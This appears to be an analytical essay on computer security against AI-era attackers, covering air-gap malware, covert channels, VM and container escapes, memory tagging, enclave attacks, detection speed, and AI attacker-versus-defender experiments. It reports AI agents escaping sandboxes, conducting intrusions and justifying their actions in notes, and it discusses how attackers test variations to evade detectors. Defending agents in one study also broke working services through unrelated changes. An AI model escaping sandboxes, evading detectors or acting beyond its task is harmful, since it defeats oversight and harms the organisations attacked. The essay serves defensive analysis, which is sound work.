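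In a study covering 15 years, the security company ESET (2021) compared 17 sets of malicious programs for attacking air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet. All 17 were built for spying, and at least one for sabotage too. All used USB drives to move data across the gap. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, a Windows feature that could start a program from a newly inserted drive.

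Most of these attacks go through an online computer, which the attacker infects, for example by email. The malware waits for somebody to plug in a USB drive and hides code on it. When an employee later uses the drive on an isolated computer, the code collects documents and hides them on the drive. The next time somebody plugs the drive into the online computer, the malware there sends the documents to the attacker. In rarer cases, ESET saw signs of an accomplice on site who handled the drives.

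ESET found no case in which attackers had sent data across a gap by sound, light or radio. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because security companies learn about new malware largely from data that their customers' machines send them, and, as ESET points out, isolated machines send none. But all 17 cases used USB drives, which is still a good reason to deal with those first.

Attackers can still use removable drives to breach isolated systems. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that ESET found a group called GoldenJackal had stolen data from European governments' isolated systems at least three times. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, February 2026) describes a new toolkit from a North Korean group. One program replaces the files on a drive with shortcuts of the same name, so that opening a document infects the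 next computer. Another hides commands and stolen files in a fake recycle bin, so the drive can relay data in both directions. Park does not identify an air-gapped victim, so the toolkit is evidence of what the group was preparing to do.

Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) summarises internal documents, obtained by the newspaper Nikkei, about a confirmed infection in Japan's army. The army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief in March 2024, and six carried malware. Nobody noticed the malware until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer. By then people had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

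The army's own account, published in September 2026, differs somewhat. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, reports that a member of the force brought in the infected drive, which did not come through official procurement. Investigators could not trace its origin. The army required staff to scan drives, but nobody had scanned this one before using it.

How well an air gap works depends on how often people carry drives across it. Suppose one drive in 1,000 carries malware that would work on the isolated network. If staff bring in ten drives a week, the chance of at least one infection in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or 41%. At one drive a week, it would be 5%.

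AI could raise the one-in-1,000 figure, for instance by finding new flaws in the programs that open files from a drive. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in Windows shortcut files in the decade before ESET's study. But an air gap is unusual in that even an AI attacker that works a hundred times faster has to wait for somebody to plug in the drive.

### Leaking data out and taking control

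Researchers have shown many ways to get data out of an isolated computer without using a removable drive. These covert channels use physical side effects of computing, such as heat or radio waves. They all require malware already on the computer, and they usually also require a receiver nearby.

In his RAMBO experiments, Guri sent data using the faint radio waves that a computer's memory gives off when it is busy. His program wrote to memory rapidly to send a 1 and paused to send a 0. A radio receiver picked up 1,000 bits per second from three metres away and 100 bits per second from seven.

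Sound carries data more slowly. In *SmartAttack* (2025), Guri sent data from a computer to an infected smartwatch using two pitches too high for most people to hear. In the test setting, each bit took 50 milliseconds, a rate of 20 bits per second. An earlier experiment, which *PowerHammer* (2018) cites, reached the same rate between laptops 19 metres apart. In Guri's *BitWhisper* (2015), one computer sent data by heating up, and a second, no more than 40 centimetres away, detected the change with its temperature sensors. This method carried at most eight bits an hour.

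The table shows how long it would take to transfer three files at these rates. The largest is one terabyte, which could be the size of a large AI model's weights. For comparison, the last row assumes a USB drive that writes 100 megabytes per second.

| Channel | 4,096-bit encryption key | 1 MB document | 1 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 3 m | 4 seconds | 2.2 hours | 250 years |
| Radio, 7 m | 41 seconds | 22 hours | 2,500 years |
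| Sound, 19 m | 3.4 minutes | 4.6 days | 13,000 years |
| Heat, 40 cm | 21 days | 114 years | 114 million years |
| USB drive | Instant | 0.01 seconds | 2.8 hours |

These times understate how long an attacker would need. At three metres, between 2% and 4% of the bits in the fast radio transmissions arrived wrong, so a 4,096-bit key would contain roughly 80 to 160 errors, and the sender would have to repeat it or add error correction. The sound transmissions also used some of their bits to mark where each message started and to check that it had arrived intact.

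Covert channels therefore seriously threaten passwords and encryption keys but pose little threat to large archives. A stolen key can still expose an archive if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of it.

Researchers keep finding new channels. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, October 2026) describes one that uses changes in USB power, which a charging phone can pick up. For the radio channel, distance and shielding work better than detection. Guri found that a thin copper enclosure blocked the signal, although he considers such enclosures too expensive for wide use. Software that looked for suspicious memory activity gave many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes constantly use memory.

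To control an isolated computer, an attacker needs a way to send commands in and see the results, as well as a way to get data out. About half of the programs in ESET's study could only send data out, so they carried out tasks their makers had chosen in advance. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. If a USB drive makes one round trip a day, an attacker who needs to see the result of each step would take about a month to complete the 32 steps of AISI's The Last Ones. AISI estimated that a human expert with a network connection would take 20 hours.

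Malware could avoid this delay by carrying an AI model that chooses the malware's next steps. The model would have to fit on the drive and run unnoticed on the infected computer's hardware, which is an obstacle for today's strongest models but less of one for small models.

### Links that carry data one way

ESET calls physically removing or disabling USB ports "the ultimate protection" against these attacks. An organisation that does this still needs some way to move data. One option is a data diode, which *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) mentions among the safeguards for such transfers. A typical diode is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so software cannot reverse the flow of data, even if an attacker fully controls the computers on both sides.

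A data diode's protection depends on which way it lets data flow. A power station can send temperature readings out to its engineers while nobody can send commands in, but malware inside could hide secrets among the readings. A research archive can do the opposite and receive documents without letting anything out, though a malicious document could still infect it.

If the organisations in ESET's study had replaced their USB drives with inward diodes, attackers could still have got malware in, but the spying programs would have had no drive to carry stolen files out. The change would have hindered a Stuxnet-style attack much less, because that kind of attack does its damage inside the network and doesn't need to send anything out.

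Diodes are awkward to use. Most network software needs a reply to confirm that data has arrived, so the operator must run special programs on both sides that work without one. If the organisation then installs a second diode in the other direction, the connection is two-way again, and its safety depends on how well software inspects the traffic. Staff who find the diode too restrictive may also go back to carrying data across on drives.

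### Separate machines, virtual machines and containers

Most organisations cannot work this way, so they put sensitive systems on separate machines and limit the connections between them. The weak points are then the services and accounts that work on both sides of the boundary. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the Astra models took over the separate research network partly through the misconfigured router. At OpenAI, agents got out of their sandbox through a service that supplied software packages.

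AI tools can add new connections of this kind. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that AI is undermining the old assumption that the networks of power, water and transport systems consist of well-separated parts. They give a hypothetical example in which an attacker doesn't need a flaw in any network barrier. An electricity company has an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident reports and notices from suppliers. The attacker alters one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation, and a hurried operator carries it out.

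A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a virtual machine monitor keeps several of them apart on one physical computer. The monitor also has to simulate disks, network cards and other devices, and mistakes in this code can let an attacker escape the virtual machine. A well-known example is VENOM, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2015 in the simulated floppy disk controller of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. Few people needed floppy disks by then, but QEMU still contained the code, so attackers could exploit it.

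The Firecracker flaw was also in a simulated device. Firecracker's designers had included few such devices to limit the places where flaws could occur, but this did not rule flaws out.

A virtual machine also does nothing about physical signals. Guri's radio channel worked from inside one, with less than 1% of the bits wrong.

Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share the host's kernel, which gives each container its own view of files, programs and the network. A program in a container can make many kinds of request to the kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles any permitted request may give an attacker the whole machine. The chains of Linux kernel flaws that Mythos Preview found are a particular problem for containers, because many chains that give an ordinary user control of the kernel would also let a program escape its container, unless a filter blocks the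 requests those chains need.

The tools around containers can fail too. In 2019 researchers found that a malicious container could take over the host by overwriting runc, the program many systems use to start containers. An organisation that runs untrusted code, including code written by an AI agent, should at least put the container inside a virtual machine, so that an attacker would usually need another flaw to reach the host.

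### Memory checks in the processor

All these software barriers depend on kernels and monitors that contain a lot of C and C++. Few organisations can rewrite that code soon, but new processors can catch some of its memory errors as they happen.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes one such system, which Apple announced in September 2025. The iPhone 17 gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a buffer overflow into the next block fails. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so a program can't use an old address to read the new contents. If the tags don't match, the system can shut the program down and record what happened.

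Memory tagging's protection is partly probabilistic. Tags in Arm's standard design, which Apple built on, have four bits and so 16 possible values. An attacker who targets a random block without knowing its tag has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching it. If the program restarts after every crash, the attacker has a 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or 64%, chance of at least one match in 16 attempts. But the attacker would cause 15 crashes on average before the first success, so memory tagging works best when defenders check crash reports for signs of an attack.

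An attacker who can learn the tag no longer has to guess it. Apple notes that researchers had found ways to do this on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by running instructions before it knows they are needed. Apple designed its own chips so that tags do not affect speculative execution. An overflow that stays inside a single block also escapes the tag check, though Apple says such flaws are very rare.

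Tagging uses some chip area and memory and slows the system somewhat. Arm's design stores a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes of tagged memory, an overhead of about 3%. Apple reports a minimal effect on performance, partly because it tags only small blocks and protects larger ones in software.

Apple's own attackers tested the system from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild real spyware attacks on the new hardware, swapping in other flaws where necessary, and failed every time. This is better evidence than most security products have, but Apple chose both the tests and the attackers.

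In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Mac with an M5 chip, even with the protection switched on in the kernel. Calif's team used Mythos Preview to help find the two flaws behind the exploit and to help develop it. They found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May.

A week is very little time to get past a defence that took five years to build. However, the attacker must already be running code on the Mac, and Calif says that getting around the protection still took human experts. Calif withheld the technical details until Apple could fix the flaws, so readers of its announcement cannot tell whether the exploit defeated the tags or avoided them. One researcher quoted in Michael Tsai's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026) still called the protection "a real improvement". That seems right, since one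 exploit does not bring back all the attacks that tagging stops. But Calif's result is evidence against treating tagging as a barrier that attackers cannot get past.

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, guarantees protection that tagging provides only with some probability. In an ordinary program, an address is a number, and an attacker who overwrites it can send the program anywhere in its memory. CHERI replaces the number with a capability, which also records where the block of memory starts and ends and what the program may do with it. The processor checks these limits at every access. It also keeps a hidden mark on each valid capability and clears the mark if anything overwrites the capability, so an attacker cannot forge one.

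| Error | Memory tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the next block | Stops it if the neighbouring tags differ | Always stops it |
| Use of an address the attacker made up | Misses about 1 in 16 | Always stops it |
| Use of memory after its release | Stops it after retagging, unless the tags happen to match | Stops it once software has cancelled the old capabilities |
| Overflow within one block | Misses it | Misses it unless the program sets tighter limits |
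| Error in the program's logic | Misses it | Misses it |

CHERI's guarantee depends on the processor and the software that hands out capabilities. If that software grants too large a range of memory, the processor will enforce the wrong limits. A capability also takes up twice as much space as an ordinary 64-bit address, and developers have to recompile their programs for new processors and sometimes change the code. Tagging requires much less change to existing software.

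### Enclaves and who holds the server

The boundaries discussed so far mostly protect a computer from the programs it runs, whereas a secure enclave protects a program from the computer's operator. It keeps the program's memory encrypted, so a hospital could analyse patient records on a rented server without trusting the cloud company's software or administrators. The hospital would still have to trust the processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as protection even from an attacker who can change any of the system's software.

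The same researchers had broken this protection in October 2025 by attacking the hardware. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains the weakness they used. When data has only a few possible values, an attacker can match each encrypted form to its original and build a dictionary. According to The Hacker News, the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attack recovered secret keys from both Intel and AMD processors. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel.

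AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its design does not cover physical attacks. Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

AMD and Schneier are both right, AMD about what its documents promise and Schneier about what many customers think they are buying. A cloud company owns the building as well as the software, so a customer who distrusts the company has reason to worry about physical attacks as well as software ones. An AI agent attacking over the internet would need a human accomplice to open a server, so the physical attack is little evidence of how well enclaves resist remote attackers. But if the attacker steals a key that a processor uses to prove it is running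 a genuine enclave, the attacker can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one to customers anywhere.

### When the barrier itself breaks

In many of these cases the barrier held, and the attacker used something defenders had allowed through it. People carried the malware across air gaps, and OpenAI's agents left through a service they were supposed to use. Defenders testing a boundary should therefore start by listing everything allowed to cross it, including updates, suppliers' connections and people carrying drives.

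This pattern fits physical separation much better than it fits software. VENOM, the runc flaw, Calif's exploit and the browser sandbox escape that Anthropic's researchers and Mythos Preview built all broke the barrier itself. Calling a simulated floppy drive a "service" that the monitor offers is accurate in a sense, but nearly every escape would then fit the pattern, and it would predict nothing. A more practical test is whether the defender could have prevented the attack by changing a permission or a rule. That would have been enough for the drives in Japan, but a system that needed the flawed part of runc needed a patch.

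It is hard to tell how often each kind of failure happens. Researchers often find and report flaws in barriers before any known attack, while misuse of permitted access tends to come to light after an incident. A count of incidents will therefore make barriers look stronger than a count of flaws would.

Past incidents also reflect what was easiest for human attackers, which, as Weston said, was usually to go around important boundaries. If a small team with an AI model can now get past one of the best protections on the market in a week, more attackers will find it worthwhile to break through them. Defenders who rely on virtual machines or memory tagging should expect them to fail occasionally and be able to patch them quickly. Making software flaws easier to find helps attackers much less against an air gap or a data diode, because they still need somebody to carry a drive, or a link that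 runs in the right direction.

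## Whether AI detection can keep pace with AI attackers

When an isolation boundary fails, defenders have to notice the intruder and stop them before they do serious harm. In Schwartau's terms, the time to detect the attack (D) plus the time to react (R) has to be less than the time the attacker needs to do that harm (P). AI is shortening P, and it can also shorten D, but defenders often lose most of their time in R, after the alarm.

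### How fast intruders move

The security industry usually measures intruders' speed by breakout time, the time they take to get from the first machine they compromise to a second. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, down from 98 minutes in 2021. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike's analysts observed, many of them at companies that pay for its monitoring, so they may not describe companies in general. They also leave out any intruder whom defenders stopped on the first machine. If those intruders were mostly slow, the average makes attackers look faster than they are. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the figures. When CrowdStrike (2026) announced them, one of its executives said security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win", and the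 company sells products for doing that.

Hutchins, on MalwareTech, accepts the numbers but doubts that AI explains them, because breakout times had been falling "at a steady rate" since before generative AI was widely available. CrowdStrike's chart supports this less than he suggests. Only the first drop, from 98 minutes to 84, came before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The average then fell somewhat unevenly, by 26%, 23% and 40% in successive years. AI may still have had little to do with it. Attackers were also relying more on stolen logins and ordinary admin tools, which let them move between systems without breaking into them. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020.

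There is now better evidence of AI agents carrying out intrusions themselves. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes four attackers whom CrowdStrike traced between May and August. All four used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and one compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, a human intruder issues dozens of commands an hour and an AI agent about 1,500, though the agents were using known exploits. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports a much broader claim by CrowdStrike's chief executive, but "AI-assisted" could cover anything from an autonomous intrusion to a phishing email that a chatbot helped to write.

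CrowdStrike introduced the breakout time metric in 2018 and is now moving away from it. Its old target for defenders was to detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and finish the repair within 60. A team that met that target would still have finished about half an hour after the average criminal intruder of 2025 had moved on to other systems.

Breakout time is an imperfect value for P in Schwartau's formula, because P is the time until real harm, which can come before a breakout or long after it. In one case from CrowdStrike's report, a criminal group persuaded an employee of an American law firm to give it remote access to a workstation. A firewall blocked the intruder's file-transfer program after 2 minutes and 44 seconds. Ten seconds later the intruder opened Google Drive, and began copying files to it just after the four-minute mark, without needing a second machine.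 CrowdStrike says it detected the theft before it was complete. One of the AI agents in Argentina took 29 seconds to change tactics after a block, so the human intruder was faster by that narrow measure.

Agents seem to gain much more over a whole intrusion. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) examines an attack in which AI agents carried out every step in under ten hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42. Unit 42 estimates that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. The agents were about 34 times as fast if that means two weeks around the clock, or eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Either speed-up would defeat a defence that was only just fast enough to stop human intruders.

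### Where defenders lose their time

In September 2026, attackers used two zero-days to take full control of the helpdesk server of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that finds and reports software flaws. AI agents ran the rest of the operation. DIVD then published its response times. According to Columbus, DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding and needed another nine hours to contain the intruders. On these figures, instant detection would have shortened the exposure by about 1%.

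*Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, while Columbus dates the attack to 21 September. If DIVD took three days to notice the attack, detection took longer than the reaction. The 19 minutes may be counted from a later stage of the attack. DIVD's volunteers had to assemble in person, so their 28-hour reaction time is weak evidence of how fast a professional team with someone on duty all night would react.

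The attack supports the case for combining defences. DIVD credits both its divided network and its response team with keeping the intruders from going deeper. But the intruders had already copied volunteers' data, and they went from the helpdesk software to full control of the server in seconds, so a faster response could hardly have prevented that first step.

Larger companies lose time in much the same way. According to Hutchins, the team that watches for attacks often has no authority to make repairs, and waiting for other departments can take days. Meanwhile, the team may wipe an infected laptop without realising that the intruder has copied a password and is using it on another machine. Hutchins estimates that a leading language model would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to read attack data as long as his article. That is fast enough for most purposes, but reading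 data is not what delays these companies.

AI detection can therefore keep pace with a fast attacker only if the organisation has already decided what the system may do without asking.

### Intruders who stay hidden

A fast response is of little use against an intruder nobody has noticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival and discovery, of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities.

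Mandiant, which Google owns, sells security services and takes its figures from the attacks its consultants investigated. The sample is unlikely to include companies that dealt with an intruder on their own, which probably makes dwell times look too long. It also excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered, which makes dwell times look too short. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to long-running espionage and North Korean cases, so the rise doesn't show that defenders got worse.

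Detection has improved, but roughly half of the victims in Mandiant's cases still learned about the intrusion from somebody else. Victims found the evidence first in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time, usually to demand payment.

Many intruders who stay for a long time do so on equipment such as firewalls and the servers that host virtual machines, which cannot run ordinary monitoring software. From one of those servers, an intruder can copy a virtual machine's disk, including its password database, without logging in to the virtual machine, so detection software inside it would not register the copying. Mandiant found that intruders using the stealthy program BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days. Many companies delete their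 logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer tell how the intruder got in.

A better AI investigator would not help with any of this unless the company also collected more records and kept them longer. The company can limit who can reach the equipment it cannot monitor. Mandiant recommends both expanding record-keeping and limiting access.

### One true alarm in a hundred

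More records also mean more false alarms. Suppose a company logs 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, which sounds excellent. Each day it produces

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

so only about one alarm in 100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes 842 hours, or full shifts for 105 people.

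Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would remove 9,900 false ones. A detector's advertised catch rate is therefore a poor guide to whether people could work with it. Hutchins blames large numbers of poor alerts for many of the backlogs that let attackers finish their attacks.

Linking events helps because an intruder's actions tend to cluster and false alarms mostly don't. Say the company has 10,000 machines, each with 1,000 events and an average of one false alarm a day. If false alarms are independent, about six machines a day will have six or more by chance. An intruder who performs 20 malicious actions on each of five machines will set off roughly 20 alarms on each. If the software reports only machines with at least six alarms, analysts get about 11 reports a day instead of 10,000, and five of them are real.

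The rule takes effect only at the sixth alarm, but a faster attacker triggers that alarm sooner. If the detector flags nearly everything an intruder does, a person typing 60 commands an hour triggers six alarms in about six minutes, while an agent issuing 1,500 an hour does so in about 14 seconds. An agent that slows down to avoid this loses some of its advantage.

Real false alarms are harder to filter out than those in the example, because one faulty software update can set off several alarms on thousands of machines. A patient intruder can also stop after five suspicious actions on each machine. Mandiant nevertheless advises security teams to link events rather than review alerts one by one. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious insiders, cites supporting evidence from an earlier experiment, in which AI agents that compared email, server and network activity raised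 far fewer false alarms than a system that looked at one source.

AI triage instead makes it practical to check thousands of alarms individually. If a model dismisses 99% of the company's false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, 100 false and 94 true alarms remain.

| Method | True reports per day | False reports per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every flagged event | 99 events | 10,000 events | 1% |
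| Have AI check every flagged event | 94 events | 100 events | 48% |
| Report machines with six or more flags | 5 machines | 6 machines | 45% |

The AI dismissed five real alarms. This is a serious failure if one of them was the only sign of an intruder, but it hardly matters if all five came from an intrusion that set off dozens of other alarms.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a real service that analyses 7 trillion events a day and picks out 14 million leads, which AI helps to sort. The service sends customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or 99 a day, which is one alert for every 142,000 leads. No team of people could sort that many leads without some automation. But these totals don't include how many of the discarded leads were real intrusions.

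According to the same report, AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do. Some of those agents presumably belong to attackers, but many companies now run their own agents, which also work at night, issue commands quickly and access many systems. As more employees use them, inhuman speed will become a weaker sign of an intruder.

### How well AI investigates

Dismissing a false alarm is easier than working out everything an intruder has done. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on the harder task. Its 370 cases, with 16.4 million log records in total, were built from 56 attacks reconstructed from published reports. In each case, the model was given an unverified lead and had to search the logs and write a report citing the records that supported its findings. The available logs varied between cases to reflect how real companies differ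 in what they record and how long they keep it.

On average, the models retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could have revealed, but they cited sufficient evidence in their reports for only 25.0%.

How bad this is depends on the defender's goal. One well-supported action is enough to raise the alarm, as Bejtlich argued, but removing the intruder requires finding every machine and password the intruder controls. A model that finds 44% of the actions might be useful for raising the alarm but unreliable for planning the clean-up, particularly if it expresses high confidence that its report is complete.

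The models also had to find a human-style attack in existing records, with no attacker reacting to what they did. A real intruder may delete logs or plant misleading ones, and can respond to the defender.

### Learning what a detector misses

A detector that catches 99% of attacks will keep that rate only until attackers learn which attacks it misses. How quickly they learn depends mainly on whether they can test attacks against the detector without the defender seeing.

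Suppose one in ten variations of an attack would get past a detector. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can try 44 variations on it and has a 99% chance of finding one that works before going anywhere near the victim. An attacker with no copy has to experiment on the victim's own network. If the defender expels the attacker after any failure, the attacker has a 10% chance of success. If the defender acts on only half of the failures, the attacker can sometimes try again, and the chance rises to

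0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

AI greatly helps an attacker who has a copy of the detector, because an agent can test attacks against it with little effort and suggest new variations. AI is much less useful when the attacker gets only one attempt.

Many companies use the same commercial detectors, however, which makes this distinction less clear. An attacker may be able to buy the product and practice against it, and one expelled from the first company can use what it learned there against the second. With the same 10% chance of evading the detector at each of 20 companies, an attacker has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning between attempts. Defenders can make practice less useful by adding private rules and decoys that no other customer has.

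They also have to be careful about what a response reveals. If a system blocks one action but leaves the intruder connected, the intruder learns which action the system detected. The agent in Argentina used its 29 seconds to switch to another route after the network's controls blocked the first. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes from the server that manages logins. Disconnecting the whole machine would also have alerted the attacker, but it would have left the agent much less opportunity to use the information.

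AI agents have not been very discreet so far. DIVD found notes in the attackers' scripts in which the agent explained why its actions were acceptable. CrowdStrike could study its four attackers because they had left their agents' working files on publicly accessible servers. Amazon's security chief has described an agent that carried out a complete attack on one of the company's decoy systems in July 2026. It took 12 minutes and 42 seconds, made no syntax errors in 94 recorded events, and apparently did not notice that the target was fake. This supports Bianco's view that decoys work well against agents, although it is a single case.

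The record includes only the agents that defenders caught, so it can't establish that AI attackers are careless by nature. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evasion than its predecessor is more useful, because Irregular chose the tests in advance. But developers had little reason to train models for evasion, while an attacker with an open-weight model and a private copy of a detector would have strong reason to.

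### AI attackers against AI defenders

A few experiments have tested AI attackers directly against AI defenders. In October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported in *Cybersecurity AI* on 23 matches between teams of AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Both teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had 15 minutes and two agents, one to attack the other team's machine and one to protect its own. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent started with only its target's network address.

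| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 24% |
| Did both, and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15% |

Defenders look far better than attackers if they only have to fix something, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019). The advantage disappears when defenders also have to keep their services running. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke things that had been working.

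The data from Balassone and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that attackers have no inherent advantage. With only 46 results per side, the gap between the success rates for breaking in and for fixing a flaw without disruption could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The two tasks are also not equivalent, since a defender can fix one flaw and still lose to another. Because 33 of the 46 machines never had an intruder, the 15% figure mostly reflects failures to patch or to keep services running, rather than successful break-ins.

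More importantly, the defenders in this study were repairing flaws, not looking for intruders, so "detection" meant finding a weakness in one's own machine. The experiment is good evidence that AI defenders can do damage when they act hastily, but it provides little evidence about whether they can detect intruders.

The Astra models have designed their own experiments and tools to break into a hardened network, so two limits on AI attackers proposed in 2025 have not lasted. Balassone and colleagues also suggested that language models are naturally better at judging than at inventing, because they favour likely sequences of text over creative ones, which was a reasonable guess at the time. The related *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reported success rates of only 20–40% in similar contests, with defence lower still, and called this a "fundamental reasoning threshold".

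*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) comes closer to testing detection and response. In an April 2026 experiment, AI attackers targeted several simulated networks of up to about 30 machines, first without defenders and then with AI agents defending them. The attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases without defenders, depending on the network and model, and in 0–55% with them.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model tested. Defending a simulated military intelligence network of about 15 machines, it completely contained the attack, with none compromised after 48 minutes. It did less well on a simulated company network, where the attacker still got in but took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines. The defenders received only general instructions, and the researchers think more specific ones would have closed much of the gap.

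This is the best available evidence that AI defenders can make a real difference. A network like Zero Energy, which fell every time when undefended, may do much better with an AI defending it. But tripling the attacker's time helps only until attackers become three times as fast, and on Zero Energy GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was already 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor's. Defenders are improving too, so whether the benefit lasts depends on whether they improve as quickly as attackers. Nobody has published a test of the Astra models against an equally capable defender.

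*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also found that the quality of monitoring decided many of the contests. Attackers used valid login details every time they spread to another machine. The defending agents also made the same kinds of security mistakes as human teams. The findings on monitoring and logins match Mandiant's experience that intruders do best where there are no sensors or where they look like legitimate users. A more capable model does not automatically fix either problem.

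There is little reliable evidence on how AI defenders compare with people. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) attempted a comparison, using small defensive agents trained by trial and error in a simulator. The agents defended a test network against an automated attacker, and five people with experience of reading logs did the same task through a dashboard and a simple form. Three people faced one attack strategy and two faced another, too few to say much about human defenders in general. The agents ran on an ordinary processor without a separate graphics card, so at least some automated defence need not be expensive to run.

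### What insurance claims can show

Insurers have evidence that laboratories lack, because they know which real companies suffered losses. In the Marsh data, hardening was associated with a 5.58-fold lower chance of a claim and monitoring with a 2.23-fold lower chance. These associations don't establish that hardening works two and a half times as well.

An invented example shows how such a number can mislead. Suppose half of all companies are well run and have a 2% yearly chance of a claim, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. Hardening has no effect whatever, but 90% of the well-run companies do it and only 10% of the careless ones. The average risk is then

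hardened: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

not hardened: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%

In this example, a useless measure would appear to make claims 3.3 times less likely. The apparent benefit could never exceed a factor of five, which is the difference between good and careless companies, so an actual figure of 5.58 would require a larger difference or some real effect. Hardening very probably has a real effect, but the ratio doesn't measure its size.

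The same problem could inflate the figure for monitoring, and other errors could shrink it. Some companies buy monitoring because they have just been attacked or know they are a target. Companies that monitor their machines also discover intrusions that others would miss, and may then claim for them. Finally, a questionnaire can more easily establish that a company has installed the software than that anybody answers its alarms at night, and on the evidence of DIVD and Hutchins, answering the alarms is the part that matters.

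Comparing the same companies before and after they bought monitoring would remove some of these differences, but not the effect of a recent attack. Insurers could get better evidence by offering free monitoring to a randomly chosen half of their smaller customers and comparing the two groups' claims. They would need many customers, since most companies make no claim in a given year. They would also learn whether automatic responses cause enough disruption to cancel out the savings.

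## Whether existing software can be repaired or rebuilt in time

Defenders need detection as long as their software has flaws that intruders can exploit. They can also use AI to find and fix those flaws until few are left, or to rebuild the software in a safer language. Either would permanently shrink the attack surface, but attackers are searching the same code in the meantime, so a lot depends on how long the work takes.

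### Why a search for flaws could end

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that defenders could find every flaw depends on how much of the code defenders can search. Until recently, both sides could examine only a small part of any large program. If each side has studied a random 5% of the code, attackers can still use 95% of the flaws they found. If AI lets defenders search 90% of the code thoroughly and fix what they find, attackers can use only 10% of the flaws they found, however hard they search.

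Repairs also last, which is the main way they differ from detection. An intruder can keep altering a malicious program until a detector misses it, but altering it cannot bring back a flaw that has been fixed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Mozilla had seen no AI-discovered flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found. It doesn't expect future models to discover kinds of flaw beyond human understanding, because people designed the browser in modules that they can reason about.

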